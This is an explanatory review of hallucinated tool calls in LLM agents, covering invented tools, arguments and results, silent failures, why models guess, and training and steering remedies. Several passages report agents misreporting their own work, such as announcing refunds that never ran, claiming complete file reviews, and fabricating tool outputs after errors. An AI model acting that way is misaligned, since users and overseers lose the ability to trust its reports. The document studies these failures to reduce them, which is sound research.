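# Grounding, retrieval verification and confidence calibration against hallucinated tool calls in LLM agents

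## What a tool call is and how it can be hallucinated

A large language model (LLM) generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. It cannot issue a refund or take other actions by itself, so developers connect it to tools such as a database, a web search, a command shell or a payment system. An LLM agent is a model that uses these tools in a loop. It calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next step until it has an answer for the user. Agents now handle customer-service requests, edit software and do people's grocery shopping.

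Language models can hallucinate, meaning they produce fluent output that nothing supports. Most early research on hallucination concerned false statements in text, but an agent can also invent the name of a tool, the values it sends to the tool, or its account of what the tool did.

### The tool-call cycle

A tool call is a structured request in which a model names a tool and its arguments. The harness, which is the ordinary software around the model, runs the call and returns the results.

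Take an online shop whose agent has three tools. `find_orders(customer_id)` lists a customer's orders, `refund_order(order_id, amount)` pays money back, and `cancel_order(order_id)` stops an order that has not shipped. A customer writes "refund my last order".

Before the model responds, the harness assembles its context, which is all the text the model can read at that point. The context contains the customer's message and a schema for each tool, which is a machine-readable definition of the tool's name, its arguments and their permitted types or values. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, these definitions go into the system message (the standing instructions that precede the conversation) in a syntax the model learned in training. The model therefore receives each tool as text, like the rest of its context.

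Next the model writes either an ordinary reply or a call. The call is also text, usually in the data format JSON, and the model predicts it piece by piece, just as it does a sentence. The harness parses the call, finds the program with that name and runs it with the arguments given. It then adds the program's output to the context and sends the updated context back to the model, which writes another call or a final answer. Handled correctly, the refund takes two calls, one to look up the customer's orders and one to refund the most recent order at the price the lookup returned.

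The model never touches the payment system. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." It sees the schema and the returned result, but not the code that runs in between. This is also true of tools that Anthropic runs on its own servers, such as web search, although the developer's application does not run the loop for those tools. Because every action starts as a request, ordinary software can inspect the request and refuse it before anything happens.

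Suppose the agent skips the lookup and writes this:

`refund_order(order_id="A-10482", amount=59.00)`

The tool exists, the schema defines both arguments, and both values have the right type. But nobody looked up an order number, and neither "A-10482" nor the price appears in the context.

### Types of tool hallucination

A tool hallucination is a call, or a report of a call, that the available tools, the task or the evidence do not support. Researchers mostly sort hallucinations by the part of the call that is wrong. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separates choosing a nonexistent or irrelevant tool from misusing a suitable one, and divides misuse into made-up argument names and bad argument values. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes selecting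 a tool from calling it in nearly the same way. The table below applies these terms to the refund and adds false reports about calls. The first three rows assume that the agent did look up the order and that A-10482 is the right number.

| What the agent writes | What is wrong | Type |
|---|---|---|
| `reverse_payment(order_id="A-10482")` | The shop has no tool of that name | Selection hallucination |
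| `cancel_order(order_id="A-10482")` | The tool exists, but cancelling an order is not refunding it | Selection hallucination |
| `refund_order(order_number="A-10482", amount=59.00)` | The schema defines `order_id`, not `order_number` | Argument-name hallucination |
| `refund_order(order_id="A-10482", amount=59.00)`, with no lookup | Nothing in the context supports the number or the amount | Argument-value hallucination |
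| "I have refunded $59.00 to your card." | No refund call ran, or one ran and failed | Invented result |

Some faulty calls are not hallucinated, such as when an agent wastes money by looking up the same order three times. *ToolScan*, an earlier error scheme that *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarises, has seven categories, including needless repeats like this, too few calls and bad formatting.

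How often current models pick a wrong tool depends heavily on the test. Qi and colleagues found that four recent strong models picked a wrong or unavailable tool in 3.9% to 8.6% of standard queries, and in 19.6% to 31.4% when the researchers swapped the correct tool for an equivalent one with a different name.

Argument values are harder to judge, because someone has to decide what counts as support. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing voice agents, has graders accept a value if they can trace it to the user's words, an earlier tool result, a policy entitlement, simple arithmetic or a standard convention such as a date format. They treat any other value as fabricated, so an order number that the agent guessed correctly is still a hallucination. Qi and colleagues count incorrect values instead, so they would not count that guess. Rates from the two kinds of scoring are therefore not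 comparable, and the stricter rule is more informative for a business that wants to predict how its agent will behave.

Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* describes this behaviour in the company's own models, using the example of a weather tool that requires a location. Asked only "What's the weather?", a Claude model may fill in "New York, NY". According to the same page, Opus models are much more likely than the smaller Sonnet models to ask for the missing location. The shop customer's request is similarly incomplete, because "my last order" identifies an order only to someone who can see the account.

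Unlike the other types, an invented result may involve no faulty call. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 1,730 failed runs on tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which a program compares the final state of the database with the correct one. In 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed retail runs, the agent told the customer that the action had gone through. One agent announced a $686 refund that was not in the database. The share was 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the current state.

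Newer models still have this problem. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files, and compared each final report with the log of what the agent had opened. In 52.8% of the 774 reviews that missed at least one file, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete. The tools all worked, so confusing tool errors cannot explain the false claims. Agents invent more elaborate results when tools do fail. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes an agent on a product-return task that met login and service errors, made up both the tool outputs and the return numbers, and declared success. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user complaints, 10.3% of the complaints were about an agent that misreported what it had done.

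### Loud and silent failures

When the agent calls `reverse_payment`, the harness finds no such tool and returns an error message, which the agent can read before trying again. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the harness marks the result as an error and includes a description, and Claude retries an invalid call two or three times with corrections before apologising to the user.

A silent failure is a wrong action that takes effect without raising an error. Whether a hallucinated call raises an error depends largely on what the harness and the tool check. If no order A-10482 exists, the shop's database will probably reject the refund. If the order belongs to another customer and the tool does not check ownership, a stranger receives $59 and the tool returns "ok". If it is an older order by the same customer, even an ownership check will not catch the mistake.

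Tools that only read data can also fail silently. *The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes an agent with access to a factory's quality records. When asked about defects at a bonding station, the agent made up a plausible identifier for the station. The query matched no rows, the tool returned an empty result, and the agent reported that the station's quality was excellent. In a controlled test with tools that accepted any string as an identifier, 43% of the identifiers across 72 calls were fabricated.

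Several experiments have measured how much the error message matters by deliberately breaking the tool and observing the agent. The fault is then in the tool rather than the call, but in both cases the agent has only the returned text to go on. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models through 1,920 trials. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and in 58.8% of those with a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of the trials where the call had worked, so some of that 58.8% may only reflect a general tendency to report problems.

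Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) found an even sharper split in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*. They forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to call a tool that never returned a usable value, then counted answers that asserted a value anyway or gave a false reason for withholding it. Under a typical deployment prompt, the rate of such answers was 0% when the tool returned an error status and 45.3% when it returned "ok" with the value blacked out.

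Agents sometimes invent an answer even after receiving an error message. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) tested four agents on longer tasks with real files and databases. The agents gave a confident wrong answer in 38.3% of runs with truncated data and in 15.3% of runs where they were denied permission. The tasks took several steps and offered other routes to the answer, which leaves an agent more room to improvise than a single question does.

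An agent can repair only the mistakes it can notice, so how visible a hallucination is affects how much damage it does. Xiong, Wang and colleagues tested this in *More Vulnerable than You Think* (June 2025). They took successful runs from ToolBench, a public collection of web services and user requests, cut each run off partway, and added one faulty step along with the tool's response to it. The fault was an irrelevant tool, a call with no arguments, a slightly wrong argument name or an altered argument value. Nine models then continued from 200 of these starting points: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-Turbo, and two sizes each of Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1 and InternLM2.5.

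The paper's summary reports that argument hallucinations reduced task success by over 12% in most cases, and selection hallucinations by less than 8%. Agents often recovered from a wrong tool by choosing another, but after a wrong argument they tended to trust the response and continue. The detailed results support the ranking of the two error types more strongly than they support the 12% and 8% figures. Only 8 of the 27 argument tests show a drop of more than 12 percentage points, and a wrong tool reduced both Llama models' success by more than 8 points. Averaged over the nine models, an altered argument value reduced success by about 12 points and a wrong tool by about 5.

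The study's design limits what those averages show. The researchers drew the wrong tool at random from outside the scope of the request, which makes it easier to spot than `cancel_order` in place of `refund_order`. They also planted the errors, so the study measures how well agents recover from errors, not how often they make them unprompted. The models are old too, so the size of the drops is probably a poor guide to current agents. The ranking seems more reliable, since the 2026 experiments with broken tools also found that agents scrutinize a response less when it looks normal.

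### Why a fabricated action costs more than a fabricated sentence

A reader can doubt, check or ignore a false sentence, but a tool call may run before anyone reads it. Qi and colleagues point out that such a call can trigger irreversible operations on real systems. *EVA-Bench* reflects this risk in its grading rules. An invented argument gets a milder mark if the tool only reads data, the call fails harmlessly and the user is never misled. It gets the lowest mark if the tool creates, changes or cancels something, whether or not the call succeeds.

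The error also spreads to later steps in the task. *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a test of long tasks with many tools, found that agents never copied an explicit error message into the arguments of a later call, but they did carry forward plausible values from silent failures and use them as evidence for the next step. In the shop example, a successful refund of A-10482 leaves a genuine record of that refund. The agent can then cite the record when it emails a confirmation and closes the case, and anyone who reviews the conversation will find the number in a real tool result.

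In November 2026, a shopping agent added four cartons of 18 eggs to investor Matt Smith's cart, and Smith checked out and received all 72 eggs (Landymore, *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, 2026). Eggs were not on his shopping list, and the agent could not explain why it had added them.

### Where the safeguards act

Grounding means tying what the model writes to definitions, documents or records outside its weights (the numbers set during training). It happens mainly before the model writes, when the harness selects the schemas and records to put in the context. For the refund, that means including the customer's actual orders.

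Retrieval verification checks that retrieved text is relevant and that it supports the proposed call. The relevance check should run when a result enters the context, and the support check should run after the agent writes a call but before the call executes. A program that searched the context for "A-10482" during the support check would find nothing.

A confidence score is a number meant to estimate the probability that a proposed tool call is correct. Once the model proposes a call, the harness can obtain a score, for example from the model's own word probabilities or by asking a second model, and use it to decide whether to run the call.

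Confidence scores are calibrated when they match accuracy, so that calls scored 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. Developers have to establish calibration outside the cycle, using many past calls with known outcomes, before they can rely on a cut-off of 0.8 inside it.

A check that runs after the model writes a call and before the harness executes it cannot catch an invented result, because the false claim appears in the final message, after the last call or in place of one. To catch a false "I have refunded $59.00", the harness has to compare the message with its log of which calls ran and what they returned.

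## Why models invent tools and arguments

The agent that invented order number A-10482 could have looked the order up or asked the customer. Research suggests three reasons why models fabricate instead: scoring that rewards guesses, habits picked up in training, and training that teaches models to reason at length before acting.

### Incentives to guess

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, developers make it more useful and truthful, often with reinforcement learning, which strengthens the behaviour that scores well when the model attempts tasks. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that hallucinations originate in pretraining and survive post-training because of how developers score models.

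The pretraining half of the argument depends on the difference between facts that follow a pattern and facts that do not. A model can learn spelling from examples, but it cannot work out a person's birthday from their name. If it has learned what sentences about birthdays look like but never saw that person's birthday, it will tend to fill in a plausible date.

To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues compare writing text with a simpler task, which is judging whether a given text is valid. Half of the test items are valid texts and half are errors drawn at random from a set E of plausible errors. Any language model can take this test if it accepts every text to which it assigns a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in the set. Each error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test. If the model accepts one, it must also generate that error with a probability above 1/|E|, which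 is more than twice as large. A similar argument covers the valid texts that the model rejects, and together they give a lower bound:

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated at that cut-off. Both corrections are small for birthdays, since each person has 364 wrong dates and pretraining pushes δ towards zero. A pretrained model that cannot distinguish true birthdays from false ones must therefore state false ones. For such facts, the paper also shows that the hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

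Order numbers are an extreme case because they follow no useful pattern. A private shop's orders were presumably never in the training data either, so nothing in the model's weights can distinguish A-10482 from A-10483. The bound applies to models as they leave pretraining, so it does not make fabrication inevitable in a finished agent. Kalai and colleagues note that a system with a database of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it answered "I don't know" to any question they couldn't answer.

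Post-training could teach a model to do the same, but the usual scoring discourages it. Most benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) award one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing scores better however small p is. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. One is SWE-bench, which runs automated tests on an agent's changes to software, so the problem extends beyond quizzes.

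Their remedy is to tell the model a confidence threshold t in the question itself and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error. "I don't know" still earns zero, and a guess now earns, on average:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above the threshold. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. Suppose the shop's agent has narrowed "my last order" down to two orders and thinks one of them has a 60% chance of being right. Under ordinary scoring, picking that order scores 0.6 points on average and asking the customer scores 0. With a threshold of 0.9, picking it scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points on average, so the agent does better to ask.

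*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, added an experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 short factual questions, first normally and then with a simple safeguard, in which it answered twice and abstained if it judged that its answers disagreed. For Gemini 3 Pro, accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, while the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from 28% of questions to 9%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. When each question included a scoring rule that deducted a point per error, the safeguard raised the scores of all four models.

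The models still guessed too much when they were told the rule. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering. A model needs a realistic estimate of p as well as the penalty for an error, and these models overestimated p.

The experiment shows that accuracy scores make a useful safeguard look bad, but not whether any developer dropped a safeguard for that reason or how much of the guessing comes from training towards such scores. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company's own summary of the research, says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, so a model that handles a stated penalty well may still guess in ordinary use. Their 2025 analysis leaves out errors that depend on context missing from the prompt,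 such as an answer about mobile phones when the user meant landlines. A request about "my last order" similarly depends on context outside the prompt.

Current models differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge in areas such as law, health and software engineering. Among the questions a model did not answer correctly, it reports the share that received a wrong answer rather than a partial answer or a refusal. The share is 4% for Gemini 4 Argon at its high-effort setting and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, the latter according to the firm's November 2026 post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. Both figures concern factual questions, not tool calls, and neither predicts how often the model would invent an argument such as an order number.

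A low rate can come from frequent refusals as well as from good judgement, and even LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%. A model with a high rate can still rank first. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the test, with 79% of questions answered correctly and a net score of 67, in which each wrong answer cancels a right one. It therefore answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it did not get right. This scoring sets t at 0.5, which is low for an agent that moves money. Google and OpenAI compete on many of the same public benchmarks, yet their models' rates are 4% and 59% respectively, so a developer can evidently resist the incentives to guess.

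Tools can reduce an agent's incentive to guess. Calling `find_orders` would raise p from almost zero to almost one, so looking up the answer scores better than guessing even under plain accuracy scoring. The incentive argument works best when no lookup can provide the answer, because the search came back empty or only the customer knows it. Kalai and colleagues make the same point about models with web search, which still gain by guessing when the search does not produce a confident answer. Incentives also do little to explain why a model would call a tool that does not exist when the right one is on its list.

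### Learned habits

A model has seen a great many tool calls by the time a developer connects it to a shop, and some names will have come up far more often than others. Qi and colleagues tested whether this leaves models with preferred tools. They gave six open models (two each from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families) 300 requests that called for a tool, but removed the list of tools. Each model answered every request ten times, at a setting that lets the output vary. The researchers then measured prior strength, which is the share of the answers that used the most common tool name:

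S(q) = max over t of (1/K) × Σⱼ 1[tⱼ = t]

Here q is the request, K is the number of answers (ten), tⱼ is the tool named in answer j, and 1[tⱼ = t] equals 1 if that tool is t and 0 otherwise. If a model answers "refund my last order" with `refund_order` seven times and other names three times, its prior strength for that request is 0.7. The six models' averages ranged from 0.61 to 0.78, although they had no list of tools to choose from.

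The researchers measured habits in argument naming in a similar way. They supplied the tool's name without its schema and compared the argument names in each answer with the most common set. The average overlap, calculated as the number of names the two sets share divided by the number of distinct names across the two, was between 0.57 and 0.71.

The researchers then tested whether these habits lead models to choose the wrong tool. In the aligned setting, the correct tool had the name the model already preferred. In the tool-conflict setting, it was replaced by an equivalent tool with a different name and a reworded description. The researchers sorted the requests into five equal groups by the strength of the model's habit. In the aligned setting, Llama-3.1-8B chose the wrong tool about 5% to 6% of the time in every group. In the tool-conflict setting, its error rate rose from 18.3% in the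 group with the weakest habits to 79.0% in the group with the strongest. Each group held only about 60 requests, but the other five models showed the same steady rise.

The comparison among groups makes the result persuasive. If unfamiliar names were simply harder to understand, the weak-habit requests should have suffered about as much as the strong-habit ones. However, the researchers did not set prior strength themselves. A model may be most consistent on requests whose usual tool has an especially clear name, such as `send_email`, and those requests also suffer most when the name becomes obscure.

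Evidence from inside the models fits the habit explanation. Qi and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-9B, recorded just before the model began its response. The classifiers detected a conflict over the tool with 85% to 87% accuracy. Among the conflicting requests, the models made more wrong choices when the classifier score was higher.

In a separate test on about 1,000 requests, the researchers changed one feature of the tool list at a time but always left a correct tool available. For example, they renamed `currency_conversion.get_rate` to `fx_historical_lookup` without changing its description. The table shows how often each model chose a wrong or unavailable tool.

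| Model | Original list | Correct tool renamed | Description reworded | Similar-looking tools added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.7% | 50.4% | 31.5% | 38.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 19.4% | 47.5% | 29.3% | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.6% | 31.4% | 14.6% | 20.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.6% | 25.6% | 11.7% | 16.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.9% | 26.7% | 10.1% | 17.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.9% | 19.6% | 9.1% | 13.6% |

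The four recent strong models made fewer errors than the two small ones on every list, but a new name still multiplied their errors by three to six. A new name caused more errors than a new description in every case, which suggests that models rely heavily on the name when they choose.

These figures probably overstate the problem for a typical business. The tests used new names that shared no content words with the old ones, and ran the strong models with step-by-step reasoning switched off. They also scored only a single call, whereas a working agent can often recover after calling a tool that does not exist. Calling a different, existing tool out of habit is more worrying, because it can cause a silent failure.

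Habits explain invented argument values much less well than they explain errors in tool choice or argument names. Across the six models, the correlation between prior strength and errors under conflict was 0.58 to 0.72 for tool choice and 0.50 to 0.64 for argument names, but only 0.30 to 0.38 for values. For Llama-3.1-8B, wrong values rose from 7.8% in the weakest-habit group to 16.2% in the strongest, while undefined argument names rose from 8.4% to 35.0%. This is probably because the correct value usually depends on the request and changes between calls. A habit could lead the shop's agent to write `order_number` instead of `order_id`, but it is a poor explanation for an invented value such as "A-10482".

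### Reasoning training

Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning steps before they answer or act. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) found that models with more reasoning invented tools more often, even though an agent that works through the refund step by step has more chances to notice that it has no order number.

SimpleToolHalluBench tests models with two requests for each of 296 tools. In the no-tool test, the model has no tools and the user asks it to use one by name, such as finding a restaurant's address with `get_restaurant_address`. In the distractor test, the user describes a task without naming a tool, and the model has only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. Two annotators reviewed the requests and removed those that a model could partly answer from memory. The model cannot complete any of the remaining tasks,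 so the right response is to say that the necessary tool is missing.

Another model, DeepSeek-R1, classified a response as a hallucination if it used a missing tool, claimed to have one, or simply answered the question. When asked for the address of the Blue Elephant Restaurant, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated a response that claimed to have used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA". The test therefore measures both invented tools and invented results.

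Yin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on synthetic tool-use tasks. The model attempted each task several times, and training reinforced the attempts that scored above the group's average. As the model got better at the tasks, its hallucination rate rose on both tests. They then repeated the training on grade-school mathematics problems that involved no tools, and the rates rose again, so overexposure to tool calls cannot be the whole explanation.

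One experiment tested the role of reasoning by training the model on the tool tasks with and without a written reasoning step before each call, keeping the data and reward rule the same.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No-tool hallucinations | Distractor hallucinations | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without a reasoning step | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
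| Trained with a reasoning step | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

The gap between 41.4% and 90.2% is the strongest evidence in the paper, but the version that reasoned also learned the task much better, gaining 0.23 in reward compared with 0.06 for the other version (last column). Its extra hallucinations might come from reasoning itself or from learning more of what the training rewarded. A fairer comparison would stop training both versions at the same reward.

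Every synthetic training task came with the tools needed to solve it, so calling a tool was always right and the model was never rewarded for saying that a tool was missing. This is a form of the incentive problem that Kalai and colleagues describe. The mathematics problems had the same gap, because each one has an answer. On this reading, reasoning makes a model better at doing whatever its training rewarded, including acting when it should not.

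Yin and colleagues ruled out one simpler explanation, that training had made the model worse at following instructions in general. The model's scores on two instruction-following tests fell by only 2.6 and 1.4 points, and its score on a tool-use benchmark rose from 13.6 to 23.5. An agent can evidently get better at using available tools while becoming more likely to invent tools.

The paper's account of what happens inside the model is less convincing. It compares the model's activations after the mathematics training with those of the original model, on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Similarity stayed above 0.9 for mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 in some layers for tool requests, which the paper interprets as damage to how the model represents tools. But the tool requests were also the only unfamiliar material in the comparison, and activations might have shifted as much for any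 unfamiliar request. Training on tool tasks instead changed the activations for tool and mathematics problems by similar amounts.

The paper also compares existing models with and without reasoning. The Qwen3 comparison is the cleanest because the user can switch reasoning on or off in the same model.

| Comparison | No-tool test, less → more reasoning | Distractor test, less → more reasoning |
|---|---|---|
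| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 34.8% → 74.3% | 54.7% → 78.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off and on | 4.1% → 5.4% | 36.2% → 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off and on | 5.1% → 8.8% | 46.6% → 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 10.8% → 17.6% | 33.8% → 42.6% |
| Kimi-K2 Instruct and Thinking | 1.0% → 4.4% | 15.5% → 21.3% |

Tool hallucination rose with reasoning in every comparison, but most of the increases were far smaller than the one in the training experiment. With 296 requests per test, the rise from 4.1% to 5.4% is about four responses. Kimi-K2, which has around a trillion weights, invented tools in only 4.4% of no-tool cases even with reasoning. The 90.2% rate comes from one small model after one kind of training, so it is a poor estimate for a current frontier agent. The study included only open models from 2025 or earlier, so it doesn't show whether reasoning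 still has this effect in the strongest systems of late 2026.

The judge, DeepSeek-R1, adds some uncertainty too, partly because it was also one of the models tested. Yin and colleagues checked a subset of its decisions by hand and found that the "vast majority" agreed with human evaluation, but they give no figure. A consistent bias in the judge would shift both sides of each comparison, so it would affect the exact rates more than the direction of the difference. The instructions in the distractor test may also inflate the rates, because they covered function calling at length but did not include the option to decline. Llama-3.1-8B failed 99.7% of those cases without any reasoning training, which left almost no room for an increase.

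None of these tests exactly matches the refund case, in which the shop's agent has the right tools but invents a value. Reasoning may even help there if it leads the agent to look up the order first. Reasoning does reduce some other errors. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. That question contained everything the model needed, whereas the shop's agent can't work out a customer's order number by reasoning without a lookup.

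## Training and steering models to fabricate fewer calls

Developers have two main ways to train a model to invent less in ordinary text. They can fine-tune it, or train it further, on a small set of questions it cannot answer, paired with responses such as "I don't know". They can also use reinforcement learning with a reward that scores abstention (declining to answer or act) higher than a wrong answer. The error penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests could serve as such a reward.

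Tool calls complicate both approaches. Whether a model can answer a factual question depends largely on what it learned in training, but whether an agent should make a call depends on the tools and information in its context. An agent asked to "Refund my last order" should act if it has `refund_order`, but should say it can't if its only tool is a calculator. A model that learned to refuse all refund requests would get the first case wrong. An agent can also do better than answering "I don't know", so training has to teach it when to look up the order, ask the customer or pick another tool.

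### Training an agent to defer

In *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) introduced Relign, a method that gives the agent two more actions. The agent can use "Change Tools" to reject an unsuitable tool and look for another, or "Talk To User" to ask for missing information.

Relign trains the model in two stages, starting with fine-tuning on 10,000 tasks from ToolBench. The researchers left 4,000 tasks unchanged. In 3,000 they replaced the right tools with unsuitable ones, so the correct response was Change Tools. In the other 3,000 they removed a detail that the call needed, so the correct response was Talk To User.

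The second stage is direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to the same input and adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The fine-tuned model attempted the tasks repeatedly, and GPT-4o sorted its actions into correct calls, deferrals and hallucinated calls. The pairs ranked deferrals above hallucinated calls but below correct calls, because ranking deferrals highest would teach the model never to act.

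Xu and colleagues tested the result on 958 tasks, of which 348 were ordinary, 262 lacked a necessary detail and 348 came with only unsuitable tools. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The reliable pass rate is the share of tasks the agent completed, minus the share in which a hallucinated call affected the outcome.

| Training | Hallucinated calls | Reliable pass rate | Calls per task |
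|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool-use examples | 50.8% | 65.3% | 2.2 |
| Deferral examples only | 23.4% | 69.6% | 1.7 |
| Preference pairs only | 46.1% | 66.3% | 2.3 |
| Deferral examples, then preference pairs (Relign) | 14.6% | 77.2% | 1.5 |

Most of the reduction in hallucinated calls came from the deferral examples. Preference pairs alone achieved little, probably because a model that has never seen the new actions rarely produces them, which leaves few deferrals to prefer. When the researchers increased the number of ordinary examples from 1,000 to 5,000, the model completed more tasks but hallucinated as often as before, or slightly more.

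A model could lower its hallucination rate by making fewer calls, because a task with no calls counts as zero. The higher reliable pass rate suggests that Relign did more than that, and the improvement extended to the ordinary tasks. But the test favours Relign in two ways. The researchers built the difficult test cases much as they built the training examples, and GPT-4o both sorted the training pairs and judged the results, so training could have taught the model to produce responses that GPT-4o wrongly accepts. In a human check, GPT-4o's judgements were 92.7% accurate. On APIBench, a separate collection of machine learning tools, Relign reduced hallucinations by about a third to a half, compared with 71% on the researchers' own test.

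In the refund case, Relign would probably make the agent more likely to ask the customer for the order number. That is safer than inventing one, but calling `find_orders` would be better. Each fine-tuning example involved only one tool, so the model got no practice using one tool to fill in an argument for another.

Yin and colleagues found that making a model more cautious had a larger downside. They applied DPO to their reasoning-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, using preference pairs that favored admitting that a necessary tool was missing over inventing the tool and its output, and calling an available tool over refusing.

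DPO cut hallucinations from 90.2% to 55.8% on the no-tool test and from 100% to 71.4% on the distractor test, but it also lowered the average task reward from 0.45 to 0.34. Reasoning training had raised that reward from 0.22 to 0.45, so DPO undid almost half of that gain. The model also still hallucinated more than it had before the reasoning training. Instructing the model not to use tools it had not been given required no further training, but it lowered the no-tool hallucination rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%.

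Yin and colleagues call this a fundamental trade-off between reliability and capability. That seems too strong, since they tested DPO on one small model with an extreme hallucination rate, while Relign improved both measures on three models. Their preference pairs did penalise needless refusals, so the lack of such a penalty doesn't explain their result. Developers should still measure completed tasks alongside hallucinations, because a model can hallucinate less while also completing fewer tasks.

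### Training on documentation and faults

Gorilla, a tool-calling model from 2023, was an early attempt to stop models from relying on remembered tool names. Its developers fine-tuned it on requests paired with retrieved documentation, so that it would learn to copy the tool's name and arguments from that documentation. For the shop, the documentation would be the current definition of `refund_order`.

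Vuddanti and colleagues (2025) introduced PALADIN, which trains agents to recover from failed tool calls. They insert tool faults into task records, annotate how the agent should recover, and fine-tune the model on the annotated records. This training is more relevant to invented results than to invented order numbers. An agent that has seen many failed calls followed by a retry or an honest report may be less likely to announce a refund after the payment system returns an error.

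### Steering a model while it runs

Steering changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A developer who can access these numbers can steer the model towards a different output by adding other numbers to them.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, used this technique to change which tool a model calls. For each tool, they took two or three requests that should lead to it and averaged the model's hidden states at the end of the prompt. They call this average a tool vector. To move the model from tool a to tool b, they added a multiple of the difference between the two vectors:

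h ← h + α × (v_b − v_a)

Here h is the hidden state at the end of a new prompt, v_a and v_b are the tool vectors, and α sets the strength of the push (usually 0.7). With a list of 15 tools, the push switched the call to the chosen tool in 56% to 78% of 210 tool pairs, depending on the model. Random pushes of the same size switched at most three pairs.

These figures measure how well steering controls which tool the model calls, even though most of the target tools did not suit the request. Someone also had to choose the target in advance, and an agent about to call `cancel_order` by mistake has no such target. Wu and colleagues tried to supply one by finding calls where the hidden state was almost equally close to two tool vectors, then steering the model towards the best-matching alternative. On a test of 995 requests, correct calls rose from 711 to 715 for one model, but fell from 713 to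 660 and from 743 to 729 for the other two.

Steering at the last layer also affects only the first piece of the tool's name, so it could not turn `get_weather` into `get_news`, which both start with `get`. The researchers tested steering of argument values in only one model, where they tried to change "Tokyo" to "Paris" in 30 trials and every argument stayed the same. After some successful switches between tools, the model invented a value for the new tool, such as a restaurant the user had not mentioned.

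Another drawback of a constant push is that it affects good calls as well as bad ones. Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, found that steering Qwen3-1.7B away from calling tools cut its calls to nonexistent tools from 11.4% to 1.1% of cases, but also its correct calls from 86.7% to 60.0%. Their method, PRISMS, therefore steers only when a detector predicts a mistake.

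To build the detector, the researchers ran each request eight times and kept those on which the model always succeeded or always failed. They identified the neurons (individual units within a layer) that contributed most to the hidden state in each group, and fitted a simple classifier to their activity:

p = σ(w · z + b)

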